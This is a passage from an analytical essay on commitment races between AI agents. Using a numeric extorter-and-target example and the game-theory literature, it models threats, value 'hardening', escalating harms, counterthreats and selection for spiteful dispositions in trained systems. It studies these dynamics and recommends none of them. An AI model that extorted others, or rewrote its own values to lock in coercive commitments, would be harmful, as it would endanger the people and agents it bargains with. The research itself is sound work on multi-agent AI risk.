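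Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so they might be rare among AGIs. Kokotajlo doubts this for several reasons. An AGI can commit itself by editing its code, and it can probably prove its commitments more easily than a person could. Some AGIs may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may also restrain AGIs less, partly because a sufficiently terrible threat can outweigh any concern about looking weak and because an AGI may not expect to meet other bullies later. He adds that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among people, especially where there is no government, and that we should want AGIs to do better than us.

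These reasons don't all favor extorters. If commitments are easy to prove, a target that commits early to refusing can prove it has done so, and extorters will then leave it alone. The point about reputation seems stronger. A person who refuses to hand over lunch money is partly protecting next week's lunch money, but a target that expects no further threats doesn't have that reason to refuse.

The last objection Kokotajlo considers is that an AGI foolish enough to fall for this argument would fall for every other argument for acting before it's too late, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. The running example suggests he is right not to. An extorter that can't inspect its target gains on average by committing if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the target will pay, so it may end up in a collision without having reasoned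 badly. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

### Could a superintelligence avoid the race?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) doesn't need to hurry to commit. It can't give in to a commitment it hasn't seen, so it can think for as long as it likes, provided that it doesn't simulate the other side in the meantime. The essay recognizes only two deadlines. The ASI must commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and before it has used so much computing power on its decision that it becomes impractical for others to simulate it and read its commitment.

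Both agents would then commit carefully, but still without seeing each other. The essay's solution is to limit the damage from small mismatches. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie, and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, because each is then 4 points short and so destroys 2 points of the other's 49. Their demands exceed the pie by 2 points, and they lose 6 points of it between them, which is wasteful but far from catastrophic. According to the essay, superintelligent agents would probably guess each other's demands well enough to keep the overlap small.

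This works less well for extortion. Two agents with equal claims to a pie can both guess that the answer is about half. In the running example, the target thinks the right payment is 0 and the extorter wants 10. It isn't clear why they would independently settle on the same number in between. The harm is also all-or-nothing, because the button destroys everything the target has.

The list of deadlines also leaves out the other side's schedule. A target still has its original values while it is thinking, so an extorter that looks at it then may see an agent that would give in. The target can safely take its time only if the extorter can predict that it will harden once it finishes thinking. Kokotajlo was partly worried about this, since he has in mind agents that decide while others watch their thoughts.

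The essay's author soon had doubts as well, and on April 13 gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The worry was that an agent might happen to imagine the other side accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The solution assumes that agents will refuse to give in to a "rock with an ultimatum", meaning an agent that has made itself completely immovable. But agents may have reason to make an exception for a rock that formed its ultimatum before it could have known about the exception. Giving in to such a rock avoids a fight, and the exception can't have encouraged an ultimatum from an agent that knew nothing about it.

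The running example shows the flaw. A target could harden against all threats except those from extorters that committed without knowing its policy. When it met such an extorter, it would lose 10 instead of 100. This wouldn't invite more threats from extorters that inspect the target, because they would know its policy and so couldn't use the exception. Every target could reason this way, and then extorters would benefit from committing blindly after all.

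A commenter on the essay argues that refusing a rock punishes the earlier agent that decided to become one, even if the rock itself can no longer learn anything. The author at first thought this was impossible when the earlier agent was too simple to simulate the one refusing, but then allowed that a simple agent might still imagine parts of a more complex agent's reasoning and respond to those. If so, the refusal would deter the earlier agent. But then the extorter was not really blind, because it had some idea of how targets would respond.

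The author still thinks that graduated punishment might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster. This claim is more modest than the title, and it no longer depends on agents being able to avoid each other's influence easily. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk still takes seriously the possibility that AIs, or the people overseeing them, will lock in commitments that rule out safer ways of bargaining.

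### Checking another agent's values

The skeptic's result for transparent agents requires the extorter to know what the target wants, and reading source code may not be enough to establish that. The target could hand over a hardened copy of itself while a different version keeps control of the money. Even with a true copy, the extorter learns little unless it also knows that no other version is waiting offline, that no owner can step in and pay, and that the target has not changed since it made the copy. The extorter has to prove the same things about whoever controls the button. An agent could let the other side inspect the machine it runs on, or have a trusted third party host it, but this could expose it to theft or sabotage.

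Theoretical work often assumes that agents have already solved these problems. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton build on research about computer agents that are transparent to each other and ask how such agents could also overcome conflicts caused by private information. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues, however, that revealing one's commitment strategy or source code may be impractical, and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

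Hardening can be a mistake for a target if the extorter's check for it is imperfect. Suppose a hardened extorter threatens every target unless it detects that the target has hardened. A target with its original values loses 10. A hardened target loses 100 whenever the extorter fails to detect its hardening, so hardening is worthwhile only if this happens less than 10% of the time.

Game theorists have disagreed about whether commitment can work if there is any noise in how it is observed. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second mover's view of the first move is even slightly noisy. This can happen in the running example too. Suppose the extorter is certain that the target has kept its original values. If its check shows that the target has hardened, it assumes the check is wrong and makes the threat anyway.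 A target that expects this has no reason to harden, so the extorter's belief turns out to be correct. If the check were perfect, the target could change the extorter's mind by hardening.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomize. If players may randomize and the noise is small, his game always has an equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a similar game that differed in signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. A little noise therefore probably doesn't defeat the skeptic's case.

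The cost of checking may be a bigger problem. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games, if the second mover has to pay even a small cost to observe the first, both players get the same payoffs as if observation were impossible. An extorter that thinks there is only a 1% chance that its target has hardened would save 0.05 units on average by checking, or $5 in the original story. If a check costs more than that, the extorter will threaten without checking, and a target that has hardened will lose everything.

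Checking also takes time, especially over long distances. If the extorter and the target are ten light-years apart, proof of either one's commitment takes ten years to reach the other. If they commit less than ten years apart, neither can have seen the other's proof before committing, just as with the two letters. Agents that are close together can have the same problem. An extorter might inspect a target on Monday and commit to a threat on Wednesday, without knowing that the target hardened on Tuesday. The *Boomerang* proposal is a protocol with a mandatory delay before commitments become binding. Good predictions would also help, since an agent that can simulate its counterpart doesn't have to wait for news.

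The two sides may not be equally good at predicting each other, though. An advanced AI might predict people almost perfectly while they can't predict it at all. Baumann reports an argument that this favors the worse predictor, because the other side can verify its commitments. If only the extorter can read the other agent, the target can rewrite its values so that it won't pay, confident that the extorter will notice. If only the target has this ability, the extorter can commit to its threat, and the target will see that it has to pay. Either way, the agent that can read the other has to adjust, so even a very good predictor has a reason not to use its ability.

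## How often both sides end up committed

Some extorters will read their targets' values before threatening anyone, and others will have reasons not to. How often threats are refused and then carried out therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is. Calculating this requires extending the running example to many extorters and many targets who meet at random.

### Many extorters and many targets

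All the extorters in this population have hardened. A share *s* of them inspect. They read each target's values correctly and threaten only soft targets (those that have kept their original values). The other extorters are blind and threaten any target with probability *t*. A share *h* of the targets have hardened. As before, a soft target pays 10 units when threatened, while a hardened one refuses, and then the target loses 100 and the extorter loses 5.

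A blind extorter still needs more than a one-in-three chance of payment to gain by threatening. Its average gain here is 10 − 15*h*, where *h* is the share of targets that have hardened, so threatening is profitable when *h* is below two-thirds.

A soft target pays 10 to every inspecting extorter it meets and to every blind one that threatens it, so it expects to lose 10[*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*] per encounter. A hardened target loses nothing to inspecting extorters but loses 100 whenever a blind one threatens it, for an expected loss of 100(1 − *s*)*t*. These losses are equal when *t* = *s*/(9(1 − *s*)). A target does better by hardening if blind extorters threaten less often than that, and by staying soft if they threaten more often.

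Suppose that all targets have hardened and nobody makes threats. A blind extorter that made a threat would lose 5, and a target that went soft would start paying the inspecting extorters, so nobody has a reason to change. The inspecting extorters are what keep the targets hard. Without them, a target would lose nothing by going soft, and even rare threats from blind extorters would make it worse to stay hard. If half of extorters inspect, targets have reason to stay hard as long as blind extorters make threats, perhaps by mistake, in fewer than 1 in 9 of their encounters. If only a tenth inspect, the limit is 1 in 81.

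If all targets are soft, every extorter threatens and every target pays 10 units. A target that hardened alone would lose nothing to inspecting extorters but 100 units to each blind one. Its expected loss would be 100(1 − *s*) instead of 10, so this state is also stable unless more than nine in ten extorters inspect (*s* > 0.9).

A tipping point lies between these states, at *h* = 2/3 and *t* = *s*/(9(1 − *s*)), where no agent gains by changing. If slightly more targets harden, blind extorters threaten less, which makes hardening more attractive, and the population moves toward universal refusal. If slightly fewer harden, it moves toward universal payment. With *s* = 0.5, blind extorters at the tipping point threaten 1 time in 9, and they carry out threats in 1/2 × 1/9 × 2/3 = 1/27 of encounters, or about 3.7%.

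### Where executed threats would come from

Extorters execute no threats in either stable state, so the skeptic's forecast about suffering holds in both, including the one in which extortion is universal. They execute threats only when the population is outside these states, either because it is still changing or because agents are wrong about its current state.

With *s*, *t* and *h* all at 0.5, 12.5% of encounters end in an executed threat. A blind extorter gains 2.5 on average by threatening, while a hardened target expects to lose 25 per encounter and a soft one only 7.5. Extorters will therefore threaten more and targets will soften. Extorters can start threatening right away, but targets may find it harder to undo a change they designed to be permanent. If every blind extorter threatens while half the targets are still hard, the rate doubles to 25%. If the targets can't change back,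 the rate stays at 25%, because blind extorters still gain on average by threatening.

AI systems could move between states more abruptly than people, since many copies of a system can share the same values. Suppose that all targets are soft, half of extorters are blind, and a developer whose system acts for 70% of the targets hardens every copy in one update. Until the blind extorters find out, 35% of encounters end in executed threats. Once they find out, they stop, because each threat would lose them half a unit on average. If the developer's system acted for only 60% of the targets, blind extorters would still gain 1 unit per threat on average and would continue. Executed threats would then make up 30% of encounters for as long as the update stayed in place, so a partial defense can be worse than none, even for the agents that adopt it.

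Mistaken beliefs can do more damage than either of these updates. Each side prefers a different stable state, and may expect the one it prefers. If all blind extorters think that targets generally pay, and all targets think that extorters have given up on threats, blind extorters carry out their threats in every encounter they have, which is half of all encounters when *s* = 0.5.

| State, with half of extorters inspecting | Hardened targets (*h*) | Blind extorters that threaten (*t*) | Encounters with an executed threat |
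|---|---|---|---|
| Universal refusal | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Universal payment | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tipping point | 67% | 11% | 3.7% |
| Evenly mixed | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Just after the 70% update | 70% | 100% | 35% |
| Each side expects the state it prefers | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Agents that meet often and hear about each other's encounters would soon correct such beliefs, but a few very powerful agents that have never met have no earlier encounters to learn from, and their first might matter most.

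### Bargaining over a surplus

Economists have studied mutual commitment mainly in bargaining rather than extortion, where two parties divide a surplus and lose only the deal if they fail to agree. Schelling considers a population in which only some people are bound by saying "cross my heart." If everyone knows who these people are, they have an advantage over the others, who can still change a price after calling it final. Two people who can bind themselves could still commit to incompatible positions, but Schelling thought that awareness of this danger would deter people from committing.

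Later models give less reason for hope. Vincent Crawford published the first formal one in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) sets out a simplified version. Two players announce demands before knowing whether they will be able to back down. Each then learns its own position. With probability *q* it effectively cannot back down, and otherwise it can do so without penalty. Whatever *q* is, there is an equilibrium in which the players fail to agree with probability *q*². If *q* is below one-half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement.

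Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, consider commitments that never fail but cost a little to make. Either one side commits and takes the whole surplus, or both follow the same strategy and very probably end up in conflict. Suppose two negotiators have 10 units to divide. They split the sum evenly if neither commits, and committing to take everything costs 0.1. Committing earns an extra 5 if the rival is flexible and nothing if the rival has also committed. The negotiators are indifferent between committing and staying flexible only when the rival has a 2% chance of being flexible, since 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. So each commits 98% of the time, and they lose the deal because both have committed 96% of the time.

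In a 2008 paper, the same economists modeled commitment attempts that can fail. Unreliable commitments can cause more conflict because they remove the main reason for holding back. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* below 1, and the burden of attempting is small enough, both negotiators try to commit to taking everything. The deal collapses if both succeed, which happens with probability *q*², or 64% of the time when *q* = 0.8.

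With the same 10 units to divide, both negotiators have reason to try to commit. Against a rival who tries, a negotiator who stays flexible gets 5 if the rival's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. One who also tries gets 10 if only its own attempt succeeds (16% of the time) and 5 if both fail (4%), for an average of 1.8. Against a rival who stays flexible, trying gives an average of 9 and not trying gives 5. Trying is therefore better in both cases, as long as it costs less than 0.8 units. But when both try, each can expect only 1.8 units, when they would have had 5 each if both had stayed flexible. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2010) explains that an aggressive rival leaves a negotiator so little to lose that even a small loophole in the rival's commitment makes the gamble worthwhile.

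A more modest demand wouldn't help either negotiator, for reasons given in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025). A negotiator has no reason to commit to 5 or less when ordinary bargaining would give them 5 anyway. A committed rival therefore demands more than 5, which conflicts with a commitment to 7 just as it does with a commitment to 10. Against a flexible rival, committing to 7 earns less than committing to 10.

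### Why refusing a threat is different

The 64% figure depends on how much worse a clash is than giving in to a committed rival. In the surplus example the two are equally bad, because a negotiator who gives in to someone who wants everything also gets nothing. If each side instead loses more than 1.25 units in a clash, on top of the lost deal, a negotiator who expects the rival to try to commit does better by staying flexible. At exactly 1.25 units the two options are equal, since 1.8 − 0.64 × 1.25 = 1. For a target that faces the button, the difference between refusing and giving in is 90.

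The target also has less to gain from committing than a negotiator does. A negotiator who is the only one to commit gets 10 instead of 5, while a target in that position gets 0, which it could have had anyway by calling the extorter's bluff. If the extorter will threaten regardless, hardening cannot reduce the target's expected loss. If each side's attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and the target can tell whether the extorter has succeeded, trying to harden raises that loss from 8 to 65.6. Unreliable commitments give negotiators a reason to risk conflict, but a target's only reason to harden is deterrence, as in the population model.

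So neither 64% nor any other value of *q*² is a reliable estimate of how often extortion ends in an executed threat. Such an estimate could be too high or too low, since the population model gives anything from 0% to 50% when half of extorters inspect, depending on what agents believe and how fast they adjust.

Some disputes fall between these cases. Suppose two agents want the same 10 units and either can fight for them. If neither commits, they split the units evenly. If only one commits, it takes everything from the flexible one. If both commit, they fight, and each ends up *g* units worse off than if it had given in. Suppose also that committing is free and always works. Committing then gains an agent 5 units against a flexible rival and loses it *g* units against a committed one, so it breaks even when the share of committed agents is 5/(5 + *g*). With *g* = 5, half of agents commit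 and a quarter of encounters end in a fight. With *g* = 45, a tenth of agents commit and 1 in 100 encounters ends in a fight.

This mixture is stable, unlike the tipping point between extorters and targets, because committing starts to lose agents money if more of them commit and starts to make them money if fewer do. Extorters and targets have different roles, so a population can settle on which of them gives way. Here both agents are in the same position, so nothing determines which one gives way, and fights continue indefinitely, as they do among the Aggressive and Passive agents that Miller and colleagues describe.

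### When commitments are weaker or more flexible

The results for negotiators assume that a commitment is equally likely to hold whatever the other side demands. Dutta shows that without this assumption, disagreement can be ruled out in equilibrium. Suppose that the cost of backing down can take any value from zero to more than the whole surplus, and that both sides learn it almost exactly after making their demands. A greedier demand then makes the rival's commitment more likely to hold, because the rival has less to gain by conceding. This effect rules out disagreement if both sides face the same cost. It also does so if their costs are independent and high enough on the whole, in which case an even split is an equilibrium.

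Dutta's example is the dispute between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. The two sides made incompatible public demands before either knew how the public would react. Hazare then attracted so much support that he had a lot to lose by backing down. The government had less to lose and gave way.

Rewriting one's values is usually closer to Dutta's pessimistic case, in which backing down carries either no penalty or one larger than the whole surplus. An extorter with a penalty of 6,000 for dropping a refused threat will not drop it for any target. But a target whose penalty is only just large enough to make it refuse one demand may still pay a smaller one. The target in the running example gave itself a penalty of 91 for paying so that it would refuse a demand for 10. If the extorter asks for 8 instead, paying counts as −99 and refusing as −100,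 so the target pays. An extorter could therefore avoid a collision and still make money by asking for less than 9 units. A target that wants to refuse every demand needs a penalty of at least 100.

Commitments that wear off tend to cause delay rather than permanent conflict. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments lapse at random and negotiators can make new ones, which produces a war of attrition. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), bargainers whose demands clash can either concede at a cost or try again in the next period. They agree immediately if they know each other well enough to abandon any wasteful plan. Otherwise, they may start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

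Miettinen and Perea find that if commitments last only one round and the parties take turns making offers, the parties agree at once and the responder has the advantage. The proposer can offer the share the responder has committed to, so it has no reason to give up anything to make a commitment of its own. Tatur shows in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that the outcome approaches a generalized version of the Nash bargaining solution as both sides' power to commit shrinks toward zero. All these results concern a surplus that is still there to divide after a failed round, so they give little reassurance to a target whose extorter carries out the threat after the first refusal.

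### When giving in sets a precedent

Agents that bargain repeatedly have another reason to be moderate. In Pei's model, two players divide a new surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or give up a small payoff to commit to a share of at least half. If their commitments clash, they lose that period's surplus but not the later ones. If both stay flexible, they divide the surplus as they did the last time they divided one. Giving in once therefore weakens a player's position in later periods.

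If the past had no effect on that default division, players would commit only to taking everything, as they do in a single meeting. Pei shows that with precedent, patient players, and commitments that lower payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both players commit to exactly half in almost every period. A player who stays flexible avoids the loss from committing but risks meeting a rival who takes everything and keeps the precedent. A player who demands everything nearly always meets a rival committed to half, and gets nothing that period.

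Suppose a player's utility is the square root of its share, the next period counts 99% as much as this one, and committing costs 0.01. If the precedent is an even split, the formulas imply that each player commits to half about 97.6% of the time, stays flexible about 2.4% of the time, and demands everything about 1 time in 7,000. The players lose the surplus to conflict in roughly 3 periods out of 10,000.

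Pei proves that such equilibria exist but doesn't show that players will reach one. One player may instead already take everything, with little prospect of the other changing that. The model also assumes that there is more to divide after every clash. That holds for two AI systems that divide a computing budget every day, but not for a target that loses everything the first time it refuses, because it has no later rounds in which to benefit from refusing.

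### Which encounters are like which model

Agents that haggle over a price, a contract or a share of joint profits are closest to the surplus models. If they commit at the same time, without seeing each other, and their commitments are only fairly reliable, deals could fail often. But they lose only the deal each time, so a failure will rarely be catastrophic. Rivals that could each seize or destroy the same resource are closer to the model of fighting, where conflict is less frequent but persists. The model of a population of extorters and targets fits one-sided threats, especially where some extorters can't or won't check what their targets have done.

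None of these models fits agents that bind themselves publicly and in a known order. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies smart contracts, blockchain programs that nobody can alter once they are running. Other programs can read them and base their behavior on them. In one example, an agent publishes a program that triggers nuclear annihilation unless another agent hands over a coin. The other agent sees the program in time and gives up the coin, just as a soft target pays an extorter that has visibly hardened. If both can publish programs, whoever publishes first generally has the advantage.

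When more than two parties are involved, the others may be able to reach a deal without a committed agent. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models groups whose members can declare that they will reject any offer below some threshold. Under majority rule, every equilibrium in the model is efficient, but if decisions have to be unanimous, there is always an inefficient equilibrium as well. Stubbornness is less attractive under majority rule because a majority can leave a stubborn member out. A group of AI systems that could reach a deal without any particular member would have the same protection, but a target cannot leave out an extorter that is able to carry out its threat.

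### Selection in place of choice

Agents might also end up with hardened values without deciding to harden. If developers keep copying the systems that get the best results, toughness could spread because tough systems win. Economists study this kind of process with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Guth and Yaari introduced in 1992. People act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences become more common. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Guth 1995) uses this approach to show that a taste for vengeance, like the one in Friedman and Singh's model, can make those who have it more successful.

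If a population of extorters and targets evolves by copying whichever values earn more by the original payoffs, *h* and *t* move in the same directions as when agents choose deliberately, and the tipping point is the same. But copying responds only to current payoffs. When half of extorters inspect and all of them threaten soft targets, the first few hardened targets lose 50 units per encounter while soft ones lose 10, so the hardened ones disappear long before they make up two-thirds of the population. Agents that plan ahead could try to harden together.

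Whether selection leads to waste depends largely on whether agents can see each other's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, analyze a population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game. If they can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If it were inefficient, newcomers could cooperate with one another while treating everyone else as the existing population does, so they would do better than the others and spread. If preferences are hidden, newcomers can't recognize each other, so they can't do this. A stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, meaning that no player could raise its material payoff by acting differently, but it may be inefficient.

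Applied loosely to extortion, this suggests that visible preferences would keep collisions from continuing indefinitely, but not that they would prevent extortion. A payment of 10 units only moves money from one agent to another, so a world where every target pays is as efficient as one without threats. If preferences are hidden, no extorter can inspect, so *s* is 0. Universal payment then remains stable, but universal refusal does not.

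Visible toughness can still spread. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) finds that a tough bargainer does better when the other side can see the toughness and adjusts to it. For an important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough. This result probably differs from Dekel and colleagues' because different preferences can arise in the two models. Heifetz and Segev compare degrees of toughness, so nobody in their population can be tough with outsiders and accommodating with their own kind, which is the combination that lets efficient newcomers take over.

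Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, reaches a bleaker result for a two-stage game in which players make demands on a common surplus. Tough behavior survives even though it may waste almost all of the surplus. In the ultimatum game, which Reed and DeScioli used in their experiment, selection eliminates toughness unless the proposer can see that the responder has committed to rejecting low offers. If the proposer can't see this, the responder gets no better offers and loses money by rejecting low ones.

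The model of fighting over 10 units helps explain when toughness spreads despite breakdowns. If a breakdown is no worse than giving in, *g* is 0 and toughness takes over completely, no matter how much the population loses as a result. As breakdowns get worse, the tough share falls. For targets of extortion, breakdowns are so bad that toughness can spread only if most extorters notice it and hold back.

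Both sides can change their values without ending up in conflict. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) studies players who commit by treating different payoffs as equally good. In one of its games, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 11, and the cooperator gets nothing. If both players treat every payoff of 10 or more as equally good, neither has a reason to betray the other, and neither could get more than 10 by adopting different preferences.

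Halpern and colleagues find that in a broad class of games, when both players coarsen their preferences in this way, each treats the other better than would be best under its original preferences. When only one does so, the change can act as a threat in games where the best response to more aggression is to back off. These results require each player to have a high enough chance of noticing a change in the other's preferences. If that chance is close to zero, coarse preferences can't sustain anything that ordinary self-interest couldn't.

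## Escalation through larger threats and stronger refusals

So far, the extorter in the running example could threaten only a loss of 100 units. If it can choose the size of its threat, hardening may not protect a target even from an extorter that inspects it first. The target's penalty for paying is finite, so a large enough harm can outweigh it.

### Raising the harm, raising the penalty

If the target is certain that the extorter will carry out a refused threat, the target refuses as long as the harm is below 10 plus its penalty. With a penalty of 91, it refuses to pay when the harm is 100 but pays to avoid a harm of 102. If it raises its penalty to 200, the extorter can threaten 300. A penalty of 500 would resist that threat, but the extorter can then threaten 1,000.

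By its original values, the target loses only 10 if it gives in at any of these steps. But one side may misjudge how far the other has escalated. Suppose the extorter threatens 300 because it thinks the target's penalty for giving in is still 200, when the target has already raised it to 500. The target then refuses, and the extorter carries out the threat. The target loses 300 instead of 100, and the extorter loses more too.

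According to Premise 2 of the skeptical argument, a capable target can make itself unwilling to yield. With a finite penalty, this is true only for harms up to a certain size. That may be enough for the target in the original story, which cares only about its own money and can't lose more than 100 units. But a target that cares about other people may have no limit on how much it can lose, because an extorter can threaten more people or something worse, as with the larger harms in these examples.

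An extorter can also make up for the target's doubt by threatening a larger harm. If the target sees only a 10% chance that the extorter will follow through, a penalty of 91 protects it only against harms up to 1,010. Miller and colleagues discuss an extreme case known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone threatens an astronomical punishment that they almost certainly can't inflict. If the target puts the chance at one in a trillion, it will still pay 10 units to avoid a harm of more than 10 trillion. A penalty of 200 raises that threshold only to 210 trillion. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI might change its utility function to make itself immune to such threats.

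### What a larger threat costs the extorter

Larger threats usually cost more to carry out. Suppose carrying out a threat always costs the extorter 5% of the harm, as it does when the harm is 100. If the cost is *c*, the extorter gains on average from threatening only when the chance of payment is above *c*/(10 + *c*). The last column of the table shows how this changes if inflicting harm costs much less.

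| Harm threatened | Cost of execution at 5% | Chance of payment needed at 5% | Chance needed if execution costs 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 33% | 1% |
| 300 | 15 | 60% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 83% | 9% |

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes the same limit as a ratio between what the extorter can gain and what it can lose. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if this ratio is above 1. If the extorter's loss is 5% of the harm, the ratio is 2 for a harm of 100, 1 for a harm of 200 and 0.2 for a harm of 1,000. At a ratio of 1, the extorter needs an even chance of payment to break even. Baumann concludes that extorters who can choose the size of their threats won't necessarily make them as large as possible.

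However, the prospect of having to carry out a larger threat restrains an extorter only if it is unsure whether the target will pay. An extorter that can read the target's penalty knows how much harm it has to threaten, and it expects never to carry out the threat. Inspection protected hardened targets when the harm was fixed at 100, but it lets an extorter that can choose the harm overcome any finite penalty.

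An extorter that can't inspect its targets must consider the mix it might meet. Suppose 60% are soft, 30% have a penalty of 200 for paying, and 10% will never pay. Threatening 100 earns the extorter 4 units on average and threatening 300 earns 7.5, so it makes the larger threat. If instead only 10% have the penalty and 30% will never pay, threatening 100 still earns 4 but threatening 300 earns only 2.5, so the extorter makes the smaller threat. Larger threats can do less damage overall. In the first population, the average target loses 30 units to executed threats of 300 but would lose 40 to executed threats of 100, because 40% of targets would refuse instead of 10%.

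This limit on escalation also depends on the demand staying the same. If the extorter threatens harm of 1,000 and demands 100 units instead of 10, it again needs only a one-in-three chance of payment. A target with a penalty of 200 would pay, since paying counts as −300 and the threatened harm as −1,000. If threats take a lot of preparation, as Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extorters may make fewer of them but increase both the harm and the demand.

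### When the brake fails

If an extorter loses only one unit for every 1,000 units of harm it inflicts, it can threaten 1,000 units of harm with a 10% chance of payment and still gain on average. AI could make some kinds of harm this easy to inflict. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that if AI improves cyberattacks more than defenses, coercion could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect.

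The brake could also fail if the extorter stopped minding the cost of carrying out threats, but hardening alone doesn't cause this. An extorter with a penalty of 6 for dropping a refused threat will spend 5 units to carry one out, but not 15, so nobody who can read its values will believe it if it threatens harm above 120. To make larger threats credible, it needs a larger penalty, such as 6,000 for harms up to 120,000. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists putting up a forfeit as one way to make a threat plausible, and here the penalty is a forfeit that has to grow with the harm. But the extorter still counts the cost when it decides whether to make a threat, so it still needs a good chance of payment.

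If the extorter rewrote its values so that money spent on harm no longer counted, any chance of payment would make a threat worthwhile. By its original values, this would usually be a mistake. If harm costs 5% of its size to inflict, threatening 1,000 units of harm with a 10% chance of payment would lose the extorter 44 units on average. Few extorters would choose such values, but competition might produce something similar. Hammond and colleagues think training AI systems against one another could select for vengeful or spiteful dispositions, for example if developers keep the systems that do best relative to the others. An extorter that valued the target's loss at 6% of its size would gain more from the harm than the 5% it spent, and would gain most from the largest harms.

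### Threatening back

A target can strengthen its refusal by making a threat of its own. In Baumann's example, the target also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of the extorter's money and $1,000 of its own. If the target is certain to press it after the extorter carries out a threat, the extorter loses 25 units in total and the target loses 110. The extorter then needs a 71% chance of payment, instead of 33%, for the threat to be worthwhile. But if the target refuses and the extorter still carries out the threat, their combined loss is 135 units instead of 105. Baumann adds that preparing counterthreats can look just like preparing to extort others, and that a willingness to use them can escalate a conflict.

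Extorters might also compete with one another. Baumann imagines a "threat auction", in which several extorters threaten the same target and each tries to threaten a larger harm than the others. The target in the running example has only 100 units, so if eleven extorters each demanded 10, it couldn't pay them all, and some would probably carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively thinks such auctions wouldn't work well for extorters, because a target that faces many demands gains less by meeting any one of them and has more reason never to pay.

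### Refusing whatever the harm

A target can stop the escalation by giving itself an unlimited penalty for yielding. No finite harm will then make it yield, so an extorter that knows this gains nothing by threatening greater harm. The "enormous disutility" that the AGI in Miller and colleagues' story gives itself for yielding to blackmail is not enough, because it is still finite.

However, the target will then refuse even if the harm falls on others. Suppose it originally cared about people, and a blind extorter commits to killing a million of them unless it gets $1,000. Once the threat is in place, paying is clearly better by the target's original values, but the target refuses and the people die. A target with a penalty of 200 would have refused only if the harm was below 210. A finite penalty leaves the target exposed to large demands backed by large threats, but it limits how much harm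 the target will allow to avoid paying.

The same is true of mistakes about what counts as a threat. If a target with a penalty of 200 mistakes an honest offer for extortion, it may refuse to pay 10 units for something worth up to 210. With an infinite penalty, it could turn down something of any value. An infinite penalty would also distort everyday decisions, because even a tiny chance of someday paying an extorter would outweigh everything else the target cared about. Removing the option of paying would be safer than giving it an infinite negative value.

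In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann mentions another option, Stuart Armstrong's proposal to cut off the utility function at a certain level. If the target counts every loss above 150 as 150, a penalty of 141 for giving in makes it refuse any demand for 10. Extorters also have no reason to threaten a loss above 150. But unless the cutoff applies only to threats, the target will be indifferent between losses of 150 and 15,000 even when no extorter is involved.

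### Hostile, neutral and friendly changes

Baumann classifies changes of values by how they affect the agents that make threats. A hostile change makes threats less attractive, a neutral one leaves them equally attractive, and a friendly one makes them more attractive. Hardening by a target is hostile because it aims to deprive extorters of payments. A surrogate goal, which redirects threats toward something harmless, could be neutral if the target still paid as often as before, but it might be friendly. Suppose Alice is afraid of death threats and makes herself care just as much about preventing the creation of a certain platinum sphere. Because making a sphere is legal and murder is not, threatening her may become easier.

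Friendly changes are undesirable because they help extorters gain resources. Hostile changes are risky because extorters may punish them to discourage others. Baumann points out that the punishment would be aimed at what the target originally valued, because only that could deter it while it was still deciding whether to change. Baumann therefore recommends changes that are as close to neutral as possible, but doesn't consider the risk of punishment a decisive argument against hostile ones. A target could adopt a surrogate goal before hardening, so that any punishment for hardening would be aimed at the surrogate.

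The Center on Long-Term Risk argues in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that an agent may demand more if it expects some arrangement to protect it from the worst results of conflict. Its counterparts will then accept the arrangement only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands.

### Is a threat against hardening credible?

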